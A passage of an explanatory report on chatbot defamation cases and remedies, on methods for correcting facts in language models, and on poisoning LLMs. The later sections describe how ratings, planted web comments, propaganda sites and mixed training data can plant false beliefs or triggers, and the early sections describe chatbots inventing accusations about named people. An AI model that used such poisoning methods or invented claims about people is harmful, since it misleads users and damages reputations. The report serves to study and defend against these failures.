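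The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in Delaware Superior Court in April 2025 because its chatbot had said he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck said he had reported the error months earlier. After he sued, a Meta executive apologised publicly and conceded that the company's first fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. The two sides settled in August 2025, before any court had ruled on whether Meta was liable. They did not disclose whether Meta paid Starbuck, but he agreed to advise the company on political bias and hallucinations.

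Starbuck then sued Google in the same court. He had complained publicly about Google's Bard chatbot in December 2023 and February 2024. An employee who had tried to help wrote to him that she had failed and had resigned. Starbuck also wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The suit covers 22 statements that came after both letters, dated between 14 August and 17 October.

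On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the case. At this stage he had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether Starbuck could possibly win. Neither side had shown the court the letters, but they could have identified the same falsehoods, reached the responsible staff and led to no action, and that possibility was enough to deny the motion. Starbuck must eventually prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Some of his other allegations look weak. For example, he relies on a chatbot response saying that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users, although the chatbot had no obvious access to that figure.

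Four of the 22 statements place Starbuck at the Capitol riot, so that claim may be a learned error. Most of the others accuse him of crimes and misconduct that vary from one statement to the next, which looks more like invention. Suppressing the sentences quoted in a letter would not prevent new inventions, so a letter is more useful if it also reports the pattern. Google could then stop the model from making any unsourced accusations about Starbuck.

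James Keene's federal suit against Google in Illinois also concerns errors that allegedly continued after the company was told about them. The television series *Black Bird* is about how Keene, who was in prison for drug dealing, befriended a suspected serial killer on behalf of the FBI. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, included the claim that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he says he complained that month and Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". In September 2026 the court let part of the case proceed. Keene alleges in an amended complaint of 14 October that the claim about a life sentence appeared in an overview again in June 2026.

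Keene also objects to the phrase "former drug-dealing kingpin" and to an answer that said his 1996 sentence was for marijuana and weapons. Court records could settle whether weapons were involved, but "kingpin" is partly a matter of judgement. Someone who is plainly right about a murder may have a weaker case on another claim, so a developer should rule on each claim separately.

### The Munich ruling

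Two related German publishers won a preliminary injunction against Google on 28 May 2026. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for the parent company's online shop. When people ran that search, an AI Overview answered "yes" and described dubious business practices. It had mixed the publishers up with other companies. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, decided the case under German law on the reputation of businesses.

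The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the overview was much the same, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A later overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google said that a machine-learning revision had replaced the old text, and argued that it had met any duty to check.

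The judges held Google directly responsible because the overview was Google's own statement and contained claims found in none of the linked pages. They were open to the idea that a duty to check might begin only once Google was notified, but the publishers had notified it twice. Even then, Google had not compared the overview with the pages it drew on, though it could have. The judges also refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. The publishers could not have sued the linked sites instead, because those sites had never made the false claims.

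*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google planned to appeal. If the ruling stands, a chatbot company in Germany could struggle to defend ignoring a complaint it could have checked against its own sources.

### Blocking, removing and replacing

"Correcting" an answer about a person can mean changing it or blocking it. In 2023 ChatGPT generated a false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for his part in a bribery scandal. He had in fact reported the bribery. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error. According to 報新聞, by February 2024 OpenAI had changed the newer version's answers about him, while the older version displayed an error message when asked about him.

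| Remedy | What someone asking about Hood would see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block the name | An error message or refusal | Hides true information, and affects people with the same name |
| Remove the false claim | An answer that doesn't mention prison | The model may invent something else |
| Replace the claim | That Hood reported the bribery | Someone has to establish the truth first |

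Blocking a name is quick and needs no verification, which makes it attractive to a company facing a deadline. But it is crude, because it affects everyone with that name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names, including "David Mayer", which many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake.

OpenAI also has a form for asking it to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers. Applicants explain why the information is wrong and prove their identity, and the company decides case by case. Confirming an applicant's identity doesn't establish that their claim is true.

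Removing the false claim would be enough for Holmen, because nobody needs ChatGPT to say that he is not a murderer. Hood needed the false claim replaced with a true account, because users asking about the bribery scandal would otherwise not learn what he did, which is to his credit.

### Would a duty to correct help people bury the truth?

A legal duty to correct after notice would give companies a reason to deal with complaints like Holmen's, but it could lead them to delete accurate statements. Suppose an answer about one person earns a company €1, and keeping a false one after notice costs it €10,000. The company then does better by deleting the answer whenever the chance that the complaint is justified exceeds one in ten thousand. If a proper check costs €100, the company has no financial reason to do one to keep an answer worth €1.

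In 2023, journalists working with Forbidden Stories, a non-profit that continues the work of threatened reporters, described how the Spanish reputation firm Eliminalia had used false copyright complaints to get unwelcome articles removed from search results. A developer that deleted a model's answers on request would be easier to exploit in this way, because the outlets whose reporting disappeared from the answers might never find out.

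One reply is to give the subject a right to have a statement checked rather than deleted. In the Munich comparison, the checker asks whether the sources support the statement, so a fraudster whose conviction is in the court records gains nothing by demanding one. The German court also noted that people generally have to tolerate true statements of fact, even damaging ones.

Even so, the ruling could suppress some legitimate criticism. Google had pointed to online reviews in which customers complained that they had not received subscriptions they had paid for, but the injunction covers the claim that the publishers fail to unlock digital content customers have paid for. However, it applies to the statements as the AI Overviews made them, and Google can still link to the reviews. The court also refused two of the ten bans the parent company requested and two of the nine its subsidiary requested.

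Another safeguard is to require evidence from the person complaining. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that someone who wants a search engine to stop linking to allegedly false articles about them must show that a significant part of the information is manifestly inaccurate, but doesn't need a court judgment first. The search engine doesn't have to investigate the facts itself. This rule works well for links to other people's articles, but it would be too strict for Holmen, who could hardly produce a document proving that he had never killed anyone. When the model made the accusation up, the developer should have to find a source for it or withdraw it.

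The source check fails when a published report is wrong. The person it describes then has to get the publisher to correct it, as Roth had to with Wikipedia, and that may take years. Meanwhile, the chatbot could attribute the claim to the publication and mention the denial, as Wikipedia does. This would still hurt an innocent person, but if the chatbot dropped claims whenever their subjects denied them, anyone could erase a newspaper's reporting.

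The actual-malice rule gives a company a reason to keep complaints away from the responsible staff if it becomes liable only when they know about an error. Google argued that letters to its legal department did not show that the people in charge of its AI knew anything, and Adams left the question open until the evidence is in. A law could remove this incentive by counting notice from the day a complaint arrives through the company's own reporting form.

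A good rule does little for people who can't afford to use it. Hood gave up his case mainly because of the cost. None of the five disputes that 報新聞 checked up to 15 November 2026 had produced an award of damages, and the one with a reported settlement involved an activist with a large following. A free appeal to an independent reviewer would help someone like Holmen more. The reviewer would have to keep the details private, because a public log of Holmen's correction would spread the murder story.

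## Putting an accepted correction into the model

An accepted correction helps users only once the developer puts it where the chatbot will use it. Suppose the small town of Elmsted elects Tomas Lind to replace Anna Berg as mayor, and a chatbot trained before the election still names Berg. The developer can add Lind's election to a store of corrections that the chatbot's software searches for each question, or get someone to fix the web page that the chatbot retrieves. The developer can also edit the model's weights directly or train the model further on text about Lind.

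| Route | What changes | How soon | Which answers it reaches | What else it may disturb | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store of corrections | A list outside the model | Almost at once | Questions that bring up the entry | Questions that bring up the wrong entry | Delete the entry |
| Source document | A published page | When the search system next reads the page | Any product that retrieves the page | Everything else that relies on the page | Ask the publisher to restore the old text |
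| Weight edit | A few layers of the model | After computing and testing the edit | Many wordings of the question, few of its consequences | Unrelated answers, especially after many edits | Restore the saved weights |
| Further training | Many weights, or a small add-on to them | Usually weeks or months | Many wordings and many consequences | Other facts and the model's general behaviour | Return to the previous version |

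### Corrections outside the weights

In a simple store, each entry is a question with its answer. Software turns every stored question into a list of numbers, so similar questions get similar lists. When a user asks something, the software finds the closest entries and gives them to the model along with the question. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested such a store on five open models. They used 506,035 questions and answers drawn from changes to Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, between February and July 2024.

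The models were almost always right when the researchers asked a stored question word for word, since they had been given the answer. They got 79% of reworded questions right, and 66% of questions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Answering took at most twice as long. As the store grew, reworded questions about older entries became harder to answer, because more irrelevant entries could come up instead of the right one. For example, the entry about Elmsted's mayor might not come up when someone asks whom to invite to open a playground there.

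The entry could also come up when it shouldn't, for instance when someone asks who was mayor in 2019. It should therefore include the date Lind took office, since Gracia's models used dates and labels well when they had them.

Fixing the source document helps people who read the page and every product that retrieves it. But the developer rarely owns the page and can't stop its publisher from changing it back. Thede and colleagues found their updates by comparing two snapshots of Wikidata and listing the facts that differed. A developer could do the same with the sources it relies on, and would notice Lind's arrival without waiting for a user report.

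### When retrieved text contradicts the weights

Both routes leave Berg in the weights, so they work only if the model follows the text it has just read. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict between the weights and the text from contradictions between two retrieved documents and from contradictions within the weights.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, each preceded by a sentence giving a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In another version, the model first answered from its weights and then saw the same sentence presented as a "new source". Claude switched to the false answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. The models switched less often when the question was about something well known. Claude switched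 on 95% of the obscure questions and 72% of the popular ones.

The instruction in the prompt made the biggest difference to whether the models followed the document. When instructed to use only the document, all five followed it essentially every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it 6–12% of the time, and the open models followed it more often, at 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3.

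An entry saying that Lind is mayor should therefore usually override the weights, particularly since Elmsted is obscure. It may do so less often if the chatbot has already named Berg in the same conversation. The model would defer to a false web page in the same way, so the developer could tell it to follow entries from the store but treat ordinary pages more cautiously. Real pages may override the weights less often than these test sentences, which were short and assertive and mostly about films, books and other creative works.

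Another approach, described in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026), selects the relevant stored entries and then lowers the probability of the model's original answer as the model writes.

### How to edit a fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes a small part of a model's weights to replace one fact. The best-known early methods are ROME, which installs one fact at a time, and MEMIT, which spreads many edits across several layers. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that later methods mostly refine the same approach.

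The approach depends on how a model processes text. The text passes through a series of layers, and part of each layer works like a lookup table. It turns what it has read so far into a list of numbers, the key $k$, and multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, $W$, to get another list, the value $v = Wk$. The value then influences the next word. To replace Berg with Lind, an editor does the following:

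1. Write the fact as a subject (Elmsted), a relation (mayor) and a new answer (Tomas Lind).
2. Locate the layers that most influence the answer, for example by interfering with one part of the model at a time and watching what changes. Record the key at the last word of the subject.
3. Leave the weights alone and adjust the value until the model completes "The mayor of Elmsted is" with Lind's name. Call the adjusted value $v^*$.
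4. Find a weight change, $\Delta$, that produces $v^*$ from the Elmsted key but hardly alters anything else.
5. Add $\Delta$ to $W$ and test the model.

MEMIT does the fourth step by minimising

$$\lambda_1 \lVert (W+\Delta)k - v^* \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term measures how far the edited layer is from producing the new value. The second measures how much the edit changes the values $V_0$ that the layer already gives for a sample of other keys, $K_0$. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between them.

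The second term is needed because different facts can have similar keys. Without it, the smallest change that installs the new value is $\Delta = (v^* - Wk)k^{\top}/\lVert k \rVert^2$. If a neighbouring town's key has the same length as Elmsted's and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it, that town's value moves 30% as far as Elmsted's. The model may then start naming the wrong mayor for the neighbouring town.

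### How to tell whether an edit worked

Researchers usually report three measures. Success, also called reliability or efficacy, is the share of edited questions that get the new answer. Generalisation is the share of paraphrased questions, such as "Who runs Elmsted's town hall?", that get the new answer. Locality, or specificity, is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same. Some studies add portability, the share of questions about the fact's consequences that the model answers correctly.

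Early papers often reported success rates close to 100%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the tests were too easy. Testers supplied the correct beginning of an answer before checking the next word. If the correct answer was "Tomas Lind", a model that would have started with "Anna" still got credit for following "Tomas" with "Lind". Testers also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any contradiction that came later.

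Yang and colleagues had the models write full answers to questions they had previously got wrong. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. One method succeeded 1.2% of the time and another 61.1%. When the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, the average fell to about 10%.

### The ripple problem

Changing one fact usually changes others. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of editing a model to name a different sibling for the musician Prince. The edited model should then give the new sibling's profession when asked about "the profession of Prince's sibling", but its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. In the Elmsted case, the edited model should give Lind's party when asked which party the mayor belongs to.

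Edited models often fail this test. AlphaEdit, a 2025 editing method, tries to protect existing knowledge by avoiding changes that affect the keys for that knowledge. Ren, Song and colleagues used it to make a long series of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026). The model gave the new answer to 69.5% of the edited questions but correctly answered only 8.6% of the questions about the edits' consequences.

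Ren and colleagues found that when a model reasons before answering, an edit can make it produce the right next word, but its reasoning then brings back the old fact. *CRANE* (2026) reports that the standard tests miss failures in reasoning models that handle both images and text, because the tests don't cover the reasoning.

One remedy is to edit the linked facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tested this on 200 questions that required two to four steps of reasoning. The average score was 9.4% higher than the best competing method's, and the advantage was largest on four-step questions. But to score a point, a model only had to assign the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Someone also has to list the linked facts first, which for a mayor might include a party, a spouse, a deputy and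 seats on several committees.

A store of corrections doesn't solve the ripple problem either. In Thede and colleagues' test, the software found both facts needed for a two-step question only 10% of the time. Even when given both facts, the models had trouble combining them.

### Thousands of edits

Each edit is small, but together they can eventually make the model lose its general command of language. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones. Methods that take earlier edits into account slow this growth but don't stop it. In an experiment on Llama-3-8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 successive edits, but making 10,000 edits in one batch still worked.

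Liu and colleagues therefore derived a way of adding edits one by one that gives the same result as a single batch. The total weight change is always

$$\Delta = BA^{-1}, \quad A = \lambda_2 K_0K_0^{\top} + \lambda_1 \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}, \quad B = \lambda_1 \sum_i r_i k_i^{\top}$$

where $k_i$ is the key for edit $i$ and $r_i$ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one the original weights give. Each new edit adds one term to each sum. The developer must keep the original weights, and the match with batch editing is exact only if the edits to different layers don't affect one another.

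Other recent editors keep working over long sequences by rescaling each edit according to a running average of all edits so far. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two such editors. The editors' performance collapsed when the researchers removed the rescaling. Many edits about one subject can still be a problem. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), an editor designed for this case scored 67.3% overall after 20 successive edits but 59.2% after 40.

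*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) leaves the main weights alone and edits a separate table of learned numbers for short sequences of words, which some recent models have, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It changes the entries that different wordings of a fact look up, with smaller changes to entries that many other texts use. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tests, though it got noticeably worse at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The method works only on models that have such a table.

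The table below shows results on two standard tests: CounterFact, which installs invented facts, and ZsRE, a set of factual questions. The studies used different models and scoring, so the results don't give a fair ranking of the methods.

| Editor | Model and test | Successive edits | Success | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit (Ren and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ZsRE | Full test set | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% |
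| Batch-equivalent MEMIT (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B, CounterFact | 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B, ZsRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 84.5% | 37.2% |
| EngramEdit (Cai and colleagues) | LongCat-Flash-Lite, CounterFact | 2,000 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
| EngramEdit (Cai and colleagues) | LongCat-Flash-Lite, ZsRE | 2,000 | 97.3% | 93.7% | 38.3% |

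The last column is easy to misread because its scores must depend partly on whether the model knew the answers to begin with. An unedited model should by definition keep 100% of its answers, but Cai and colleagues' unedited model scored 86.8% on CounterFact and 41.6% on ZsRE. Compared with those starting points, EngramEdit did little damage. The 8.8% for Qwen3-8B is harder to interpret, but the score was already 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so the next 9,000 did little further harm.

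### Editing against retrieval

Retrieval has beaten weight editing in the broadest comparisons. In Thede and colleagues' test, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits, while the retrieval store was nearly three times as accurate as the editing methods on the updated facts. Ren and colleagues compared weight editors with SCR, a simple retrieval method, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. After successive edits, the model with SCR correctly answered 90% of the edited questions, 90% of the paraphrases and 45% of the questions about consequences. With AlphaEdit it scored 46%, 35% and 8%, and with ROME 1%, 0% and 0%.

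These comparisons did not include EngramEdit or the batch-equivalent method, so they don't show whether retrieval would outperform those too. Weight editing also has the advantage of not slowing the model down. With a store, the software has to search on every question, including the great majority that have nothing to do with Elmsted.

### Further training

To make the model use the new fact more widely, the developer can train it on many documents that treat the fact as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this to Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*, using 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents of many kinds, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts.

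They then gave the trained models tasks that involved the false fact only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models usually applied the fact, and often defended it through a four-turn debate with another model. Prompted models also used the false facts, but often gave them up when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly all the tests. Training was less reliable for facts that contradict basic science, such as a false law of gravity, but this probably isn't a problem for a plausible correction such as the name of a new mayor.

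The main drawback is that correcting a single fact about a mayor takes a lot of text, 80,000 documents. The model also tended to bring up the new fact in unrelated answers when the training data lacked the web texts and a special marker at the start of each generated document. The trained beliefs withstand argument, so a user who spots a mistaken correction may find it hard to talk the model out of it.

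Training on many facts together takes less computation per fact. Thede and colleagues trained small add-ons to the weights on successive batches of Wikidata changes. This worked well for the first 100,000 updates, but the gains then faded. Blending the add-ons after each batch preserved the gains across all 506,035 updates. The developer can restore the original model by removing an add-on, but can't remove only the correction about Lind from an add-on that contains thousands of other facts.

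### Systems that keep learning after release

Most companies that provide language models release new ones every few months, according to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*. A few deployed systems are updated much more often. Cursor can update Composer every five hours. It also collects users' reactions to Tab, its code-completion system, which handles over 400 million requests a day, and releases a new version every 1.5–2 hours. In one reported improvement, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

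Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has used a system that keeps learning which driver to send to which rider. Before releasing it everywhere, Lyft tested it by switching between the old and new systems.

Lyft, like Cursor, gets a kind of quick feedback that wrong facts rarely produce. Both companies' systems also learn from millions of reactions at once, so nobody can identify what any one reaction changed. A developer that wants to reverse individual corrections would have to add them to the model separately, outside this kind of learning.

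### Records for undoing a correction

Undoing a correction is easy only if the developer has kept the right records. For the Elmsted correction, the developer should record the official election result, the date Lind took office, who approved the change and everywhere it installed the change. Cai and colleagues recommend verifying updates, letting only authorised people make edits and auditing the effects.

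The developer should also keep the original weights and store each edit separately. With Liu and colleagues' formula, the developer could in principle remove the Elmsted edit by subtracting its term from each of the two sums and recalculating $\Delta$. Cai and colleagues switched off EngramEdit's changes for one fact at a time, and the model went back to favouring the old answer on average.

Before each release, the developer should run regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that worked before. For Elmsted, these would include several wordings of the question, the name of the mayor in 2019, the mayor's party and the mayors of nearby towns. Some damage will be less obvious. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes a low-compute way to predict which facts an edit may disturb, by measuring how similar their representations are inside the model. The developer could add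 those facts to the tests.

Testing a release also requires a large random set of unrelated questions. If a release spoils one answer in a thousand, a test of 500 questions has a 61% chance of missing all the damage, and a test of 3,000 has a 5% chance. When a test fails, the developer can install half of the corrections and test again. If a single correction out of 64 is to blame, six rounds will find it. This is practical for weight edits but takes a lot of compute if each round requires new training.

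The developer should then release the new version to a small share of users first, while keeping the old one available. During this stage, the developer should check the accuracy of the new version's answers as well as users' ratings, because users liked the faulty version of GPT-4o in its trial.

Rolling back a correction has to cover every route the developer used to make it. Suppose a new version of the model has learned that Lind is mayor, and then a court annuls the election and Berg returns to office. If the developer only deleted Lind's entry from the store, the model would still answer "Lind" from its weights. The developer would have to replace the entry with one that names Berg, and keep that entry until it releases a version with the right mayor in the weights.

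## False corrections and how many it takes to change a model

Some corrections are false when they arrive, unlike the one about Elmsted's new mayor, which was true when the developer installed it. An engineer who has read only the first version of Regulation 10/2011 may make an honest mistake and report a right answer about simulant D2 as wrong. Supporters of Anna Berg who sincerely believe the election was rigged may all report that she is still mayor. A packaging maker that knows the D2 test is mandatory may pay someone to send in hundreds of reports that it is optional. Of these, only the packaging maker is poisoning the model, which means deliberately feeding it false or harmful data to learn from.

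Training on a false claim has the same effect whatever the sender intended, but the three cases call for different defences. Showing the engineer the corrigendum will probably settle the matter. Berg's supporters are harder to persuade, and a search for fake accounts won't find them, because they are real people with one account each. The packaging maker can study each defence and look for a way around it.

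False claims can reach a model through ratings, written corrections, and web pages it retrieves or is trained on. Ratings seem safest because users can only approve or disapprove of what the model has written.

### Poisoning by ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) at MIT and IBM tested whether one user could teach a model a falsehood through ratings alone. They trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. In 200 of these, a simulated attacker had got the model to state an invented fact, such as the existence of an imaginary animal, and had rated the statement up. The other 1,800 were ordinary feedback.

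Before training, the model chose the invented fact over the truth 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker had elicited the statement. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%, and with 250 to 1,000 poisoned ratings it was 75–87%. Adding ordinary ratings did little to weaken the effect. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, probably because the ordinary ratings were about other subjects and didn't train the model to reject the news.

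In all these tests the model had to pick one of two statements. The 2026 version of the study adds open questions, like those a real user would ask, and on these the effect is much weaker. With up to 2,000 poisoned ratings, the model still answered questions about the imaginary animal and the financial news as before. The falsehood appeared only when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, and then in 16% of answers. Training the model to write insecure code was much easier. With only 200 poisoned ratings, it did so in 60% of open coding tasks, perhaps because it could already write such code and the ratings only had to make it more likely to.

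So at realistic doses, users of this model would seldom have seen the invented facts. The researchers also simulated the whole process and filtered nothing, whereas commercial developers may have safeguards. They describe the effects as comparable when they used DPO, another preference-tuning method, but the figures they give are much lower, at 11% for forced choices and 5% for open answers.

Attackers would have much more control if they could write the corrections themselves. To find the most that preference tuning could teach, Hillel and colleagues also wrote the false answers into the training data instead of getting them from the model. They again poisoned 10% of 2,000 examples, but the model now stated the falsehood in 93% of its open answers. A developer that trained directly on the text of users' corrections without checking them would give every user this kind of access.

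Models also differ widely in how much poisoned training data affects them. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of a set of preference data so that the preferred answers mentioned a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever the question ended with a particular sentence. After training, that sentence raised the rate of such mentions by less than 1 percentage point on average in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. In a later version of the paper, Fu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant in some model families but not in others.

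### Poisoning by documents

The best-known figure on poisoning, 250 documents, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. A bigger dataset therefore doesn't protect a model by diluting the poison.

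However, these documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, called a trigger, rather than to believe a false fact. Hardly anything else in the training data contains the trigger, so nothing contradicts what the documents teach, whereas every document that states a true fact contradicts the false version. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

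Changing a model's factual beliefs seems to take more documents. When Slocum and colleagues varied the number of training documents, false beliefs typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed more. That range is 8 to 40 times the 250 documents, but the comparison is rough because Slocum and colleagues were changing a finished model.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) describes models that switched abruptly from true to false answers during continued training on false statements. A developer that sees no change after one batch of bad data therefore can't assume that the next batch will be harmless. The models' answers about common, concrete facts shifted more than their answers about specialised ones.

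An attacker who doesn't own any websites could still post comments on other people's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attempt to post on a random web page would end up in training data:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The researchers detected comment sections on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters of one public dataset. At those rates, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 comments and nearly 8 million to plant 10,000. They posted nothing on real sites, where protection against bots would probably lower the success rate further.

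Graf and colleagues then trained small models on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these comments made up 0.1% of the text, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond as a chatbot does, only 2.6 points of that 19-point increase remained, compared with 7.4 of 18.6 points in the smallest model. This is encouraging for large models, but the largest one tested had only 1.3 billion parameters, and the comments were more opinion than checkable fact.

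### Sites built to influence chatbots

The remaining route is retrieval. In a July 2026 study reported by InternetUA, the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models to questions about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin founded this propaganda outlet, and the EU has sanctioned it. About one in six answers supported the claims, another 31% used them without naming the source, and 52% refuted them. A model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story linking senior Ukrainian officials to cryptocurrency mining at state power stations, and cited the foundation as its source.

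The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) found a much higher rate in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so this is not a general error rate, and a contested claim isn't always false. In NPR and NewsGuard's August test, by contrast, chatbots mostly debunked propaganda that had attracted published rebuttals. The rule on simulant D2 is more like GDI's topics, because so few pages discuss it that a handful of false ones could dominate the search results.

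InternetUA also summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company. The agency planned sites that looked like Wikipedia to influence search engines and chatbots. At least three, aimed at Armenia, went online before their hosting provider blocked them. A German project called for about 200,000 pages, with staff editing hundreds of articles a month. The documents don't show that any chatbot's answers changed. If such pages got into training data, they would far outnumber the documents Slocum and colleagues needed, though they would be spread over many claims and filters would remove some of them.

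### Why general benchmarks miss the change

When Hillel and colleagues wrote false answers into the training data, the model stated the falsehoods in 93% of its open answers. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. A general benchmark averages over many subjects, and an attacker needs to change the model's answers on only one. The full version, MMLU, has 14,042 questions, so if one were about simulant D2, a wrong answer would lower the score by 0.007 percentage points.

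A fall in a model's MMLU score would not prove that it had been poisoned. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained one copy of a model on false statements about capital cities, for example that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy on true ones. The poisoned copy's score fell by 4.39 points, only 0.31 points more than the other copy's, and that difference could easily be chance.

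Direct questions about the fact are a better test, but they still miss some of the damage. Tian and Rizoiu built a guessing game in which a simple program picks a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is one of a certain four. After training on 1,000 false statements per capital, eight models favoured the false capital in 96–100% of direct comparisons. But the program picked the false capital only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training.

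Conversely, with 500 statements per capital, two small models still preferred the true capital for some countries when asked directly, but those countries accounted for 38 of the 81 games in which the program switched from the true capital to the false one. A tester who asked only the direct question would have missed these switches.

Real misinformation is also harder to test for, because it usually contains more than one false claim. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model said there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training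 on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers included the number 183, so a tester who searched for it would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

### Poison that works only in a mixture

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a suspicious batch of data can pass a test on its own, before developers add it to the rest, and still do harm later.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model's habits can pass to a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data. A copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. With these added, the copy answered Michael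 in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly links German to the task, and the link never shows in ordinary chat, which doesn't involve number lists. The clean lists have the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the habit that the copy picks up is

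$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

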